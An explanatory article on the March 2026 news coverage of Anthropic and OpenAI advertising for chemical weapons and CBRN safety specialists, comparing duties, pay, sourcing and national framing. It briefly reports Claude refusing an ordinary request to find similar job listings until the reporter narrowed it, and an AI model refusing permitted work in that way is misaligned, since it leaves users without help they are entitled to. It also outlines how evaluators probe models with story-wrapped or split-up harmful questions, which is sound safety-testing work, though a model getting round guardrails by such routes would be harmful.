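# Press and public reaction to Anthropic and OpenAI advertising for weapons experts, March 2026

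## What jobs did Anthropic and OpenAI advertise?

Anthropic and OpenAI are American artificial intelligence companies based in San Francisco. Both build large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on request. Most people know these models as the chatbots Claude, made by Anthropic, and ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. In March 2026, news outlets in many countries reported that both companies were advertising for specialists in chemical weapons, explosives and biological risks, at salaries of several hundred thousand dollars a year. Most of the work described in the adverts is testing software and writing rules for it.

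### Why a chatbot raises a weapons question

Companies train general-purpose language models on a wide range of human writing, including writing about chemistry. Much of that chemistry is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate work and weapons. For example, an emergency doctor and a poisoner both need to know how a poison acts on the body. A model without chemistry would be useless to the doctor, so companies mostly try to control which questions the model answers and how fully.

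Much of this material is already available in libraries and on websites, but the usual concern is that a chatbot could also make up for a user's lack of skill. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) drew a comparison with coding, art and translation, which AI has already made easier for people without training. The fear is that it could do the same for deadly technologies. A model that can debug a student's program might also be able to tell someone where an attempt to make a weapon went wrong, which a textbook cannot do.

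Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in a January 2026 essay, which Axios quoted in *Help wanted* (2026). Amodei named biological attacks as the most worrying scenario. He did not expect an attack as soon as the ability became widespread, but he saw a serious risk that, across millions of people and a few years, someone would carry out a major one, with casualties potentially in the millions.

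Some evidence of attempted misuse came later, in September 2026, when Anthropic published a catalogue of eight months of misuse of its models. The Irish Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) covers the most serious part. According to Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, the company said no other firm had publicly shared evidence of this kind. Because this is Anthropic's own account and the efforts were only "possible" ones, it supports the claim that some users may be trying to build such weapons, but does not show how much a model could have helped them.

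Guardrails are the rules, training and filters that stop an AI model from giving harmful help. Both companies were hiring people to build guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, but they looked for quite different people.

### Anthropic's policy manager

Anthropic's job posting, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), lists ten duties, several of which overlap. The word "policy" is a little misleading, since the person would mainly write rules for how a model behaves, and lobbying governments is not among the duties.

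The first duty is to design evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. The specialist would write questions about chemical weapons, explosives and other energetic materials (substances that release a lot of energy quickly), put them to the model and judge the answers. A chemist is hard to replace as a judge because only correct answers about a weapon are dangerous, and a software engineer cannot reliably tell them from fluent nonsense. A related duty is to find the limits of the model's dual-use knowledge, so that the company knows how far the model can help.

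Anthropic also wants threat models, which are written accounts of how an attack might unfold, including who would attempt it, what they would need, where they would get stuck, and whether an AI model could help them get past that point. The advert specifies "precursor identification, synthesis routes, and weaponization techniques", which means the ingredients, how the substance is made, and how it is turned into a weapon. Knowing these steps helps the company decide which requests to worry about. A guardrail may be very useful around the hardest step but does little around a step that any attacker could manage alone.

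The policy manager would also review what real users type into Claude and what Claude answers, looking for signs that someone is breaking the company's rules on chemicals and explosives. Because no team can read everything, the same person would work with software engineers on systems that detect suspicious conversations and tools that enforce the rules automatically. When a colleague or a system flags a query as dangerous, the policy manager would quickly decide whether the danger is real and what to do about it.

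The rest of the job is to turn expert knowledge into requirements precise enough for engineers to build and test. For example, a chemist may know that a certain kind of question is harmless in general terms but dangerous once it involves quantities. Anthropic asks the specialist to supply these requirements, to help set guardrails and the benchmarks a model must meet, and to watch for new threats that would make the old rules obsolete.

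Anthropic wants a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, with a focus on explosives, energetic materials or chemical weapons, and 5 to 8 or more years of experience in defence against such weapons. It also wants knowledge of how high-yield explosives apply to radiological dispersal devices, or "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. Strong candidates might have worked for a national laboratory, a defence contractor, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons.

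Anthropic lists the PhD and the years of experience under the heading "You May Be a Good Fit If You". The formal minimum, given further down, is a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and Anthropic urges people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. Cyber Daily, in *5 years of experience required* (2026), overstated the requirement by describing five to eight years as a minimum.

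Anthropic advertised the job at $245,000 to $285,000 a year. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) gave that range in January, as did Cyber Daily in March, and it was still in the advert in late April. One listing offered the job in San Francisco and New York, and another offered it in San Francisco and Washington with remote work possible. The duties were the same in both.

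### OpenAI's researcher, threat modeler and research lead

OpenAI spread the kind of work described in Anthropic's post over several jobs, most of them tied to its Preparedness team, which measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The March coverage focused on one of these jobs. Cyber Daily quoted at length from a post for a "frontier biological and chemical risks researcher", and the quoted sentences about the role match OpenAI's listing for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* almost word for word.

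The researcher would mainly be responsible for the "scientific validity" of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. That means designing new tests around realistic threats, such as CBRN and cyberattacks, and keeping old tests in working order. OpenAI mentions that tests can go stale, for instance when every new model passes and the score is no longer informative. They can also "silently regress", meaning that they break without anyone noticing, so a faulty test can produce a reassuring result. The researcher would choose the questions, build the graders that score the answers, write the rubrics the graders follow, and advise on thresholds, meaning the scores at which the company should start to worry. The results go into reports that executives use to decide whether to launch a model, and into the system card, which OpenAI publishes to describe a model's testing.

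OpenAI wants experience in machine-learning research engineering, in monitoring such systems, or in building applications on language models. It also wants a "red-teaming mindset" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points). It mentions no degree in chemistry or biology and no experience with weapons. Apart from the title, the only sign of the subject is the acronym CBRN in a list of example domains. OpenAI had advertised nearly the same text in January as *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), with neither biology nor chemistry in the title, so the job seems to have acquired its alarming name without much change in its content. Cyber Daily's headline described both companies as looking for "chemical weapons experts", which fits Anthropic's post well but OpenAI's badly.

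OpenAI restricts the post to "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum in the United States. It says the work may involve technology or technical data under American export controls, which cover arms and other sensitive goods.

OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes a broader job. The person hired would write and maintain threat models for every kind of misuse, including biological attacks and cyberattacks, and for the possibility that an AI system escapes human control or improves itself. They would also check that OpenAI's tests cover the risks that matter, estimate how much risk remains once guardrails are in place, and explain to colleagues why an expensive precaution is justified. OpenAI wants a background in threat modelling, risk analysis or security, and a strong grasp of the research on keeping AI systems under control. The salary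 is $325,000.

OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025) advertised an earlier job, open in September 2025, that was the most closely connected with building guardrails. The Research Lead would run the whole "mitigation stack" against chemical and biological misuse across OpenAI's products, from preventing harmful answers to acting against the users who sought them, and would make the final technical trade-offs. OpenAI wanted experience in deep learning, training large language models and deploying safeguards at scale. A background in biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous organisms, was "nice to have". The job paid $460,000.

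The OpenAI job most like Anthropic's is outside the Preparedness team. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes a senior post writing the rules for how models handle chemical and biological questions, and for this job OpenAI does look for strong expertise in chemistry, biology or biosecurity. It pays $207,000 to $295,000, which contains Anthropic's range. These listings suggest that OpenAI's large salaries are for machine-learning engineering, and that expertise in dangerous substances pays about the same at both companies.

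### Which salary the March reports meant

Sources give $445,000, $455,000 and $460,000 as the top of OpenAI's pay. The $460,000 figure was both the flat salary of the Research Lead, the OpenAI job Konrad wrote about in January, and the top of the researcher's range at the time, $310,000 to $460,000. By June OpenAI was advertising the researcher post at $295,000 to $445,000, and Axios gave the same range in July.

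OpenAI probably changed the pay range before the March reports. It posted another safety job, *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), on 13 March at $295,000 to $445,000, and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, another post in the Preparedness team, has the same range. In late March, the Asia Business Daily's *Offering Up to $600,000 a Year* put OpenAI's pay for such specialists at around $300,000 to $450,000, which looks like the same range rounded. However, a copy of the researcher post under its new title still lists the old range of $310,000 to $460,000, so either OpenAI changed the title before the pay or the job board kept an out-of-date figure.

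The remaining figure, $455,000, matches neither range. The Jerusalem Post, citing BBC News, gave the salary as up to £335,000 ($455,000), and Cyber Daily gave only the dollar figure. £335,000 is about $445,000 at $1.33 to the pound and about $455,000 at $1.36, so someone may have converted the salary into pounds at one rate and back at another, or mistyped a digit. Both explanations are guesses, but the job itself is not in doubt, and its top salary in March was most likely $445,000.

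Cyber Daily wrote that OpenAI's role paid "almost double" Anthropic's. That is roughly true if OpenAI's maximum salary is compared with Anthropic's minimum. But OpenAI's maximum, taken as $445,000, is 56 per cent higher than Anthropic's maximum, and its minimum is 20 per cent higher than Anthropic's minimum.

### One question, from the written policy to the reviewer

To illustrate the duties, suppose a user asks a chatbot how far a toxic industrial chemical would spread through a building after a leak, and how long the rooms would stay dangerous. The user could be a safety officer writing an evacuation plan or someone who intends to cause the leak, since both need to know this.

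Each company starts with a usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. In principle, a rule against helping with attacks covers the second user, but the model has no way to identify which user is asking. In its Model Policy Manager advert, OpenAI asks where the boundary lies between legitimate scientific inquiry and information that could enable misuse. A ban on the topic would leave the safety officer without help, so a sensible policy sorts answers by what they would let someone do. The model might explain freely how to recognise a leak, ventilate a room and get people out, and might discuss spread in general terms, but it would decline to give anything that helped make the exposure worse. The policy writer arranges these distinctions in a taxonomy, a sorted list of kinds of request, which engineers use to choose training examples.

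An evaluator then tests the model with many versions of the question, such as one from a self-described safety officer, one wrapped in a short story, and one broken into harmless-looking pieces over several messages. A grader scores each answer against a rubric. The model can fail by helping an attacker or by refusing to help the safety officer, and tightening the rules against one failure tends to produce more of the other. Konrad encountered the second kind while reporting on these adverts, when Claude refused to help him find similar jobs at other AI start-ups until he narrowed the search.

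The filter is a separate program that reads conversations as they happen and flags the ones that look dangerous. Even a good filter has trouble with rare events. In a hypothetical example, users ask a million chemistry questions, and ten of them come from people with bad intentions. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones will raise about 10,009 flags, nine of them correct. If the company automatically punished every flagged user, almost all of the people it punished would be innocent.

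A human reviewer reads the flagged conversations, starting with the worst scores. The full conversation gives the reviewer context that the original question lacked. If the user went on to ask about assembly points and when to call the fire service, the reviewer can close the case in a minute. If the user went on to ask how to keep the building's alarms from sounding, the original question is hard to read as innocent, and the reviewer can suspend the account and call in the rapid response staff. A reviewer who is a chemist may also notice something a layperson would miss, such as a vague question that only someone with a particular weapon in mind would think to ask. The reviewer then sends the wording of that question to the evaluators, who add it to the next round of tests.

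## How did the adverts become news, and how did people online react?

Anthropic had been advertising for a chemical weapons specialist for about nine weeks before the job became international news. The job board MisuJob dates the first known listing to 13 January 2026, for a job based in San Francisco or Washington. Another board had the same text by 16 January. Anthropic may have posted the advert on its own site before MisuJob's date, but it can't have done so much later.

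The earliest known article appeared on 21 January, eight days after that listing, when Alex Konrad wrote about the job in Upstarts Media, a newsletter on start-ups. The week before, the newsletter had covered Anthropic's and OpenAI's move into health technology, and a reader had replied with the advert. Konrad searched LinkedIn for similar jobs at other AI start-ups and found only OpenAI's Research Lead post. Most outlets wrote about a different OpenAI job in March.

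Konrad treated the adverts as only partly surprising, since the companies already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had advertised for a biosecurity scientist more than a year earlier. So Konrad asked the companies and others why the jobs were appearing now, and published the answers for paying subscribers.

The March reports discussed below don't credit Konrad. The paywall and the newsletter's smaller audience than the BBC's may have kept the story small in January, when the advert was only a curious detail in a story about health technology. By March, Anthropic was in a public fight with the US Department of War, which may have made the word "weapons" in one of its job titles more newsworthy. These explanations are guesses, because none of the outlets said why it covered the story.

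### How a two-month-old advert passed for new

A second listing appeared in early March, with New York in place of Washington. On 10 March a job board showed Anthropic's advert as four days old, which dates it to about 6 March. Cyber Daily wrote on 18 March that Anthropic had posted the job on LinkedIn "roughly a week ago", or about 11 March. The dates may differ because of rounding, or because Anthropic posted the job on LinkedIn a few days later than elsewhere.

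Anthropic's advert hardly changed between January and March. Anthropic moved a paragraph promoting the job as a "unique opportunity" to shape how AI handles sensitive chemical information from after the long list of qualifications to near the top, under the heading "About this Role". The duties, qualifications and salary stayed the same, and nothing in the March version indicated that there had been an earlier one.

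Job board dates are a poor guide to when a job was first advertised, because they often record when the board received its copy. One board marked the New York version "Posted April 1, 2026", although it had been online since early March. Another dated a Washington version to 28 April. Both dates are later than the press coverage, the first by two weeks. The January date may be unreliable for the same reason, but the second copy and Konrad's article independently show that the advert was online that month.

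It is less clear whether Anthropic reposted one vacancy or had two. The advertised city changed from Washington to New York and back, which could mean that Anthropic couldn't fill one job and kept renewing the advert, or that it had two openings with the same description.

The adverts were older than some reports suggested. Cyber Daily wrote that the two companies "have begun advertising", and in South Korea, Financial News' *Anthropic hires weapons experts to "block AI-powered lethal weapons"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun hiring. Anthropic had started advertising about two months earlier, and OpenAI had posted similar adverts since at least September 2025.

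Headlines in Semafor, Financial News and New Zealand's B2B News (*Anthropic hires weapons expert to block AI misuse*, 2026) all used the word "hires". This is ordinary headline shorthand, but someone who read only the headline could think that a weapons expert had already started work. None of the three named a person who had taken the job, and Anthropic was still advertising it at the end of April.

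Similar adverts made news again in the summer. Axios wrote about Anthropic's safety openings on 15 July, and The Next Web followed with *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*, which credited Axios. This time the jobs were for enforcement analysts, who act against users that break the company's rules. One job covered radiological and nuclear harms, and others covered chemicals and explosives or financial fraud. The Next Web gave the pay as the mid to upper $200,000s in its article but as "mid-six-figure salaries" in the line under its headline, which most readers would take to mean about $500,000.

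### Who drew on whom

The BBC published its report on 17 March, according to Financial News. Semafor credited the BBC in an item published at 8:21 that morning in New York, so the report must have been online by 12:21 p.m. in London. Financial News published its own version, also crediting the BBC, almost exactly twelve hours after Semafor's.

B2B News followed on 18 March and took Anthropic's reply from the BBC, as did the web portal GMX in *Anthropic looking to hire a weapons expert to prevent tech misuse*. The Jerusalem Post credited the BBC for the salary figures and Semafor for a passage on Claude's use in the war with Iran. On 19 March, *Anthropic, OpenAI hiring chemical, weapons experts to avoid 'catastrophic misuse' of AI* (Agarwal, 2026) summarised the story in three sentences for the Indian news app Inshorts and referred readers to the Indian Express.

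Other reporters worked from the adverts themselves. Capacity's *Anthropic scrambles to avoid 'catastrophic AI misuse' with weapons expert hire* (2026) came out on the same day as the BBC's report and quotes both companies' adverts without mentioning the BBC. Cyber Daily quoted them at greater length a day later. In *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*, for the Scottish site DIGIT, Sim quoted a line about candidates being comfortable with ambiguity, which the other outlets had left out, but wrongly wrote that a PhD was required.

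Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* cites no source. It mentions OpenAI's threat modeller, a job missing from the reports that credit the BBC, so its writer had either looked at more of OpenAI's listings or relied on someone who had.

A report that quoted an advert could still have relied on the BBC, and the salary figures suggest that at least one did. The Jerusalem Post, B2B News, GMX and Cyber Daily all gave the top of OpenAI's pay as the puzzling $455,000. OpenAI's page may have shown that number for a few days in March, so four reporters could have read it separately. But three of the four also called the salary almost twice Anthropic's, which compares OpenAI's maximum with Anthropic's minimum, and several people are unlikely to have made that lopsided comparison independently. Cyber Daily probably read the adverts and took the comparison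 from the BBC or from someone who had copied it. B2B News credited Reuters for its salary figure, so the number may have spread by more than one route.

For the same reason, four outlets printing $455,000 is not much better evidence for that salary than one outlet printing it.

Some reports also presented the remarks of the story's main critic, Stephanie Hare, as coming from more than one person. Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*, asked whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle information about such weapons, and pointed out that no treaty covers the practice. B2B News, GMX and Sim all quoted Hare by name but introduced the quotation with "some observers", "some experts" and "experts" respectively. None of them named a second person. Silicon Canals quoted Hare's words but attributed them to "tech researchers". The Jerusalem Post attributed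 the question to "researchers" and stated the remark about treaties as fact, without attribution.

Together, the five articles name only one critic of the hires, Hare, but someone who read them all would probably think that a group of experts had publicly opposed the hires. Others may well agree with Hare, and the objection is no weaker for coming from one person.

The Jerusalem Post treated Semafor's work in much the same way. It repeated Semafor's comparison with coding, art and translation, in the same order, then attributed the warning about weapons to "some experts".

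Only three reporters or outlets are known to have put questions to the companies: Konrad in January, the BBC, and Mashable, an American technology and culture site. In Mashable's *Anthropic is looking for a weapons and explosives expert. Here's why* (2026), which was circulating by 20 March, an Anthropic spokesperson explained which team the job belonged to and what the company's rules forbid. B2B News and GMX repeated Anthropic's statement to the BBC that the job resembled others it had already created. Given that statement, reporters should have been more careful about calling the hiring new.

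Financial News also attributed to Anthropic a quotation calling the move a measure to stop AI from producing or advising on dangerous information "in the first place". The quotation is not in the advert. It may be a paraphrase that became a quotation during translation from English to Korean and back.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on these adverts, *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse*, doesn't fit this sequence because it is dated 13 March, four days before the BBC's report. The OECD states on the page that an AI system wrote the text, which refers to an "article" that the system was classifying. So either someone had published a report by 13 March, or the database gave the entry the wrong date. The system also classified the adverts as an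 "AI hazard", its label for events that could plausibly lead to harm, which is odd because the adverts were part of an attempt to prevent harm.

### The reaction on X and LinkedIn

According to Mashable, many people first saw the job on X (formerly Twitter). Some assumed it was a joke. Others thought of Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the *Terminator* films that accidentally creates Skynet, an AI that tries to destroy humanity. Mashable did not say when these posts appeared, so they may have helped to prompt the BBC's report or been prompted by it. The OECD's early date weakly suggests that the posts came first.

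The disbelief is easy to understand. "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives" is a strange job title at a company known for a chatbot, and someone who sees it in a feed without the job description can't tell whether the manager would work for or against such weapons.

Skynet is a poor match for Anthropic's concern, however. In the films the machine attacks people, whereas the person Anthropic wanted to hire would mostly deal with people trying to use AI to harm others. Semafor treated the danger of AI itself going wrong and the spread of deadly knowledge as separate concerns. The joke combined them, which probably helped it spread, since far more people have seen *Terminator* than have thought about the chemicals used to make weapons.

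Konrad had a similar reaction in January. The line about dirty bombs was startling, but the details of the advert made it clear that the job was to prevent one, and Konrad was "thankfully" able to tell readers so. Konrad was still uneasy afterwards, worrying instead that the danger might have grown if a company needed such a person.

Some people who approved of the hire had the facts wrong. gentic.news' *Anthropic Seeks Chemical Weapons Expert for AI Safety Team* welcomed it as a sign that AI safety was maturing, and cited a post on X by @rohanpaul_ai. The article gave the job a different title, "CBRN Specialist, AI Safety", placed it in Anthropic's "Preparedness team", and said Anthropic had a "Preparedness Framework". The team and the framework are both OpenAI's. The duties it listed don't match Anthropic's advert either, so the writer seems to have worked from the post on X without checking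 the advert. The page showed 14 views four hours after publication.

The only reported sign of a reaction on LinkedIn, where Anthropic had posted the job, was Sim's remark that the post seemed to be attracting relatively few candidates. Sim gave no figure. A small number of applicants would be expected even if everyone approved of the job, because few people have a doctorate in explosives or chemical weapons and several years' experience of defending against them, and some of those who do would apply through Anthropic's own site or hear of the job from a colleague.

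None of this shows how common each reaction was. Mashable wrote "some" and "others", named no users and counted no posts. Its writer clearly enjoyed the Skynet comparison and returned to it in the article's last line, so may have been more likely to include the jokes than duller comments.

Even a full count of the posts could misrepresent opinion, because people who are alarmed or amused are more likely to post than people who are indifferent. Suppose that 200,000 people see the advert on X, and nine in ten think it is sensible while the rest are alarmed. If one in 200 of the first group replies, they write 900 posts. If one in 20 of the alarmed group replies, they write 1,000. A small majority of the replies would then express alarm, although 90 per cent of the people who saw the advert were not alarmed. These numbers are invented, and with different ones most replies could be calm even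 though most people were worried. The replies can show that a reaction existed and what it was about, but other evidence is needed to show how many people shared it.

The website Startup Fortune's claim that most people who read the listing came to accept it has the same problem. The claim is plausible, since Konrad's first alarm at the dirty bombs gave way once the purpose of the job was clear. But testing it would require knowing what the same people thought before and after they read the advert, and people who joke about a job title, then read the description and decide it is fine, rarely come back to say so. Those who read the description would also not be typical, since most users who see a job title in passing never open the advert. None of the other outlets reported a count that could support the claim.

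A poll could measure public reaction better, but none of these outlets cited one about the hires. The results would depend heavily on the wording. People asked "Should AI companies hire chemical weapons experts?" would know roughly as much as someone who had seen only the title on X. "Should AI companies employ chemists to stop their chatbots from helping poisoners?" describes the same job but would almost certainly get more support.

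## How did outlets in different countries frame the adverts?

The March reports described the same few jobs, and many took their facts from the same BBC article, but they emphasised different things. Some were about people who might learn to make a bomb from a chatbot, and others were mainly about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, gave media research its best-known definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). He wrote that to frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what should be done. He added that omissions may matter as much as anything in the text, since readers are unlikely to think of a problem or a remedy that nobody mentions.

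The March coverage presented the hiring of weapons experts in roughly three ways: as a remedy for a danger, as a detail in a political quarrel, or as a danger in itself. Reports about a town advertising for a second fire inspector could differ in the same way, even if every sentence in them were true. One might open with last year's warehouse fire, another with the mayor's dispute with the fire brigade, and a third might ask whether anyone should know so much about how the town's buildings burn.

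### The BBC's version, as others retold it

The retellings of the BBC's report overlap enough to show most of what was in it. GMX and The Jerusalem Post both credited the BBC and neither credited the other, so the points they share probably come from the BBC. Both said that Anthropic wanted at least five years' experience and knowledge of dirty bombs, and that an AI tool might guide someone towards chemical or radioactive weapons. They also reported a concern that the work could expose AI models to more information about weapons, even if developers instruct the models not to use it. Both noted that no treaty covers the practice and that the industry keeps warning about its own technology without slowing down. They also mentioned the war with Iran and Anthropic's reply that it had created similar jobs before.

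In Entman's terms, the BBC seems to have used two frames in one article. In the opening, as GMX reports it, the problem is a user who wants a weapon, and the remedy is the specialist. Later, the remedy becomes a second problem, because the company would be handling dangerous knowledge without outside supervision. Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher whom the BBC quoted, supplied the moral judgement: "All of this is happening out of sight." In remarking on the lack of a treaty, she also hinted at a different remedy, international rules, which no company can provide by hiring someone.

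GMX may have changed the order. Still, other outlets could use either half of the article, and some used only the opening.

### Deadly knowledge within easy reach

Semafor published a three-paragraph item within hours. It described the problem as "the democratization of deadly technologies" and attributed it to AI letting people do things they have no training for. It blamed nobody in particular, and it presented the AI companies only as dealing with the risk, although they make the technology that creates it.

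Semafor's newsletter item doesn't mention Hare or anyone else with doubts about the hiring, so someone who read only that newsletter would have seen the specialist presented as the solution to the problem.

Capacity, a British trade publication for the telecoms and data-centre industry, started from the same danger but made it sound more urgent. Its headline described Anthropic as "scrambling" to avoid a catastrophe. Anthropic had first advertised the job two months before the article and was still advertising it six weeks after, which is hard to reconcile with "scrambling". The headline also slightly misquoted Anthropic's advert, giving "catastrophic misuse" as "catastrophic AI misuse".

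Capacity then moved from one kind of misuse to the problems of AI in general. Four of the article's ten paragraphs are about warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the loss of entry-level office jobs, biological terrorism, surveillance in countries such as China, and the difficulty of holding AI companies to account when there is so much money to be made. Only the warning about terrorism has much to do with a chemist who tests a chatbot.

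Amodei is also the only person Capacity quotes, so all its evidence that the hire was necessary comes from the head of the company that was hiring. He may be right, but readers would learn more from an independent source.

In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily framed the adverts as a story about recruitment and pay, with companies bidding for rare skills. It led with "Up to $600,000 a Year" and presented the hiring as an industry-wide trend by listing Microsoft, Google and Meta alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

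The article also called the safeguards "ethical", an odd word for the tests, detection software and rule enforcement described in Anthropic's advert. A company could want all of those for purely commercial reasons.

### Alarm first, reassurance later

Mashable opened with alarm, calling the job posting "most unusual, and unsettling", and jokes about Skynet followed. It then played down the alarm by turning to LinkedIn, where Anthropic had "merely" posted a listing, and relied on the advert's own explanation. Mashable presented the problem as mostly a misunderstanding that reading the job description would clear up.

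The article circulated under at least two headlines. One ended with "Here's why", and the other was *Anthropic wants to hire a weapons expert. Its not what you think* (2026). The second headline works best on readers who already suspect that Anthropic wants to make weapons. It gives other readers that suspicion and suggests that the article will dispel it, but those who don't open the article may keep the suspicion and never see the explanation.

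The German gaming site Mein-MMO gave the purpose of the job in the headline of *One of the largest AI companies worldwide is looking for weapon experts*, which goes on to say that the aim is to prevent abuse of the models. The introduction states that the job has nothing to do with arming anyone. The article, which includes the subheading "For the Protection of All", then addresses questions such as why an AI company needs a weapons expert at all and how real the danger is.

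Mein-MMO lists the BBC among its sources but leaves out Hare's criticism, so the article gives readers no reason to doubt that the job would protect them. It mentions the Pentagon dispute and presents Anthropic as the cautious party. The article ends abruptly with the story of a man who sold his house after ChatGPT advised him on how to paint the walls. This is probably a plug for another article on the site, but it makes the ending gentle. The English text is the site's own machine translation, so its exact wording is weaker evidence of framing than the order of the material and the omission of Hare's criticism.

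In July, by contrast, Axios called a later batch of Anthropic's safety jobs "32 very scary job openings" and invited readers to learn from them how AI might end civilisation. But the frightening thing is the misuse that people in these jobs would be working to stop. Axios also described the 32 jobs as roles to keep people from building weapons with AI, but listed financial scams and cybercrime among their subjects, so fewer than 32 must concern weapons.

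### The adverts as part of a military story

Other outlets treated the adverts as the latest development in Anthropic's dispute with the US government. Financial News, also South Korean, opened by describing Anthropic as a company that had clashed with the Department of Defense over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, before mentioning the job. Its headline went further and presented the hiring as a way to "block AI-powered lethal weapons".

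An AI-powered lethal weapon would be something like a drone that picks its own targets. Anthropic's job concerned chemical weapons and explosives, which can kill without AI. The headline therefore linked the job to the subject of the Pentagon dispute, although the two involve different kinds of weapons.

*Anthropic Hires Chemical Weapons Expert Amid Pentagon Legal Clash*, an article by Somatirtha for the technology site Analytics Insight, attributes the job and its timing to Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence contracts. But the label dates from March and the first known advert from January, so the lawsuit cannot be why Anthropic created the job. It could at most have prompted Anthropic to post the advert again, and Somatirtha offers no evidence of that.

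The Jerusalem Post gave more than a quarter of its article to military uses of Claude, including American operations in Iran and Venezuela. It also widened the purpose of the jobs, saying in its opening that the companies want to prevent "military or catastrophic misuse", although neither advert mentions misuse by armed forces. Its frame is the most complete of all the accounts, in Entman's sense, because it names a problem and a cause (rules that lag behind the technology) and suggests a remedy (outside regulation and clear limits on acceptable use).

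In Australia, Cyber Daily spent most of its article on the two companies' adverts for similar safety jobs, then gave its last five paragraphs to defence contracts under the heading "The department of AI war". In that section, OpenAI presented itself as the safer company. It compared its guardrails favourably with Anthropic's and then, in the article's final quotation, criticised "other AI labs" for relying too much on usage policies. Cyber Daily printed no reply.

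Agarwal had only three sentences for the Inshorts story and used one to say that the US was reportedly using AI tools in its war with Iran, leaving out Hare's criticism and Anthropic's reply. Sim mentioned the war, the lawsuit and Hare. Silicon Canals set the adverts against military uses of AI. Digital Watch, published by the diplomacy-training organisation Diplo, used the same dispute to describe a tension between commercial growth and safety.

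Many of these writers linked the adverts to other subjects with the verb "come", followed by "amid", "as" or "after". The Jerusalem Post wrote that the "hiring push comes amid" concerns about AI, and Cyber Daily that the search for experts "comes as" OpenAI accepts a defence deal. Sim used the same construction for a hiring campaign, Digital Watch for a recruitment drive, Agarwal for hires and Somatirtha for a "move". Even Capacity, which ignored the military story, used it to introduce Amodei. The wording puts two facts next to each other without claiming that one caused the other, though readers may well infer that it did.

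### What the reports included and left out

The table compares ten articles. "Outside critic" means someone from outside the companies who questions the hiring.

| Outlet or writer | Country | Main problem | Outside critic | Military context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMX | Germany (in English) | Misuse by users, then the hiring itself | Hare | Iran war |
| Semafor | United States | Deadly technology within easy reach | None | Dispute with US government |
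| Capacity | United Kingdom | Dangers of AI in general | None | None |
| Sim | United Kingdom | Misuse, and who sets the limits | Hare | Iran war, Pentagon dispute |
| The Jerusalem Post | Israel | Misuse and missing rules | Unnamed researchers | Iran war, Pentagon dispute |
| Cyber Daily | Australia | Handling of dangerous information | None | Rival defence deals |
| Digital Watch | Switzerland | Commerce against safety | None | Pentagon dispute |
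| Somatirtha | India | Dispute with the Pentagon | None | Pentagon lawsuit |
| Agarwal | India | Misuse by users | None | Iran war |
| Mein-MMO | Germany | Misuse by users | None | Pentagon dispute |

Nine of the ten articles mention the war or the government dispute, but only two name a critic of the hiring. Readers were therefore much more likely to connect the job with the Pentagon than to read an argument against it.

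None of the ten quotes a chemist, a former weapons inspector or anyone else who has worked on defence against chemical weapons. Such a person could have told readers whether a chatbot's help would matter much to an attacker, and the whole story depends on that question. Hare is an expert in technology, and Amodei runs Anthropic.

All ten also left out the part of the job that affects the most people. Anthropic wants the specialist to "review and analyze traffic", which means reading people's conversations with Claude. A reporter could have led with privacy, under a headline such as "Anthropic seeks chemist to read users' chats". The problem would then have been surveillance by the company, and the remedy might have been a limit on what its staff may read. This frame would have been at least as faithful to the advert as the one about the war. Perhaps nobody used it because "chemical weapons"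 was in the job title and the monitoring was fourth in a list.

### Did the country make a difference?

The framing didn't vary consistently by country. Capacity and Sim both wrote for British publications, but one left out the military story while the other included nearly all of it. The two South Korean papers focused on the Pentagon and salaries. In India, Somatirtha wrote about a lawsuit and Agarwal about a war.

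An outlet's usual subject matter seems to explain its framing better than its country does. Cyber Daily's publisher also owns Defence Connect, and the reporter has written for both, so it is unsurprising that the article has a section on defence contracts. Digital Watch covers technology policy for diplomats, and it treated the adverts as a policy question. A gaming site's readers probably use chatbots and want to know whether to worry. The Jerusalem Post is the clearest possible case of national influence, because Israel was fighting in the war that its article discusses, but the article also drew on Semafor, an American outlet, for the passage about Claude's use in Iran.

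One or two articles per country are too few to describe a national press. Nearly all of these articles were written for readers of English, and a Korean newspaper's English edition may select and present stories differently from its Korean one. No March reports in Romanian, Croatian or Turkish turned up, nor did the coverage by Euronews and Newser, so this section includes especially little continental European reporting. It is unknown whether or how outlets in Romania, Croatia and Turkey adapted the BBC's account.

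### Errors of fact

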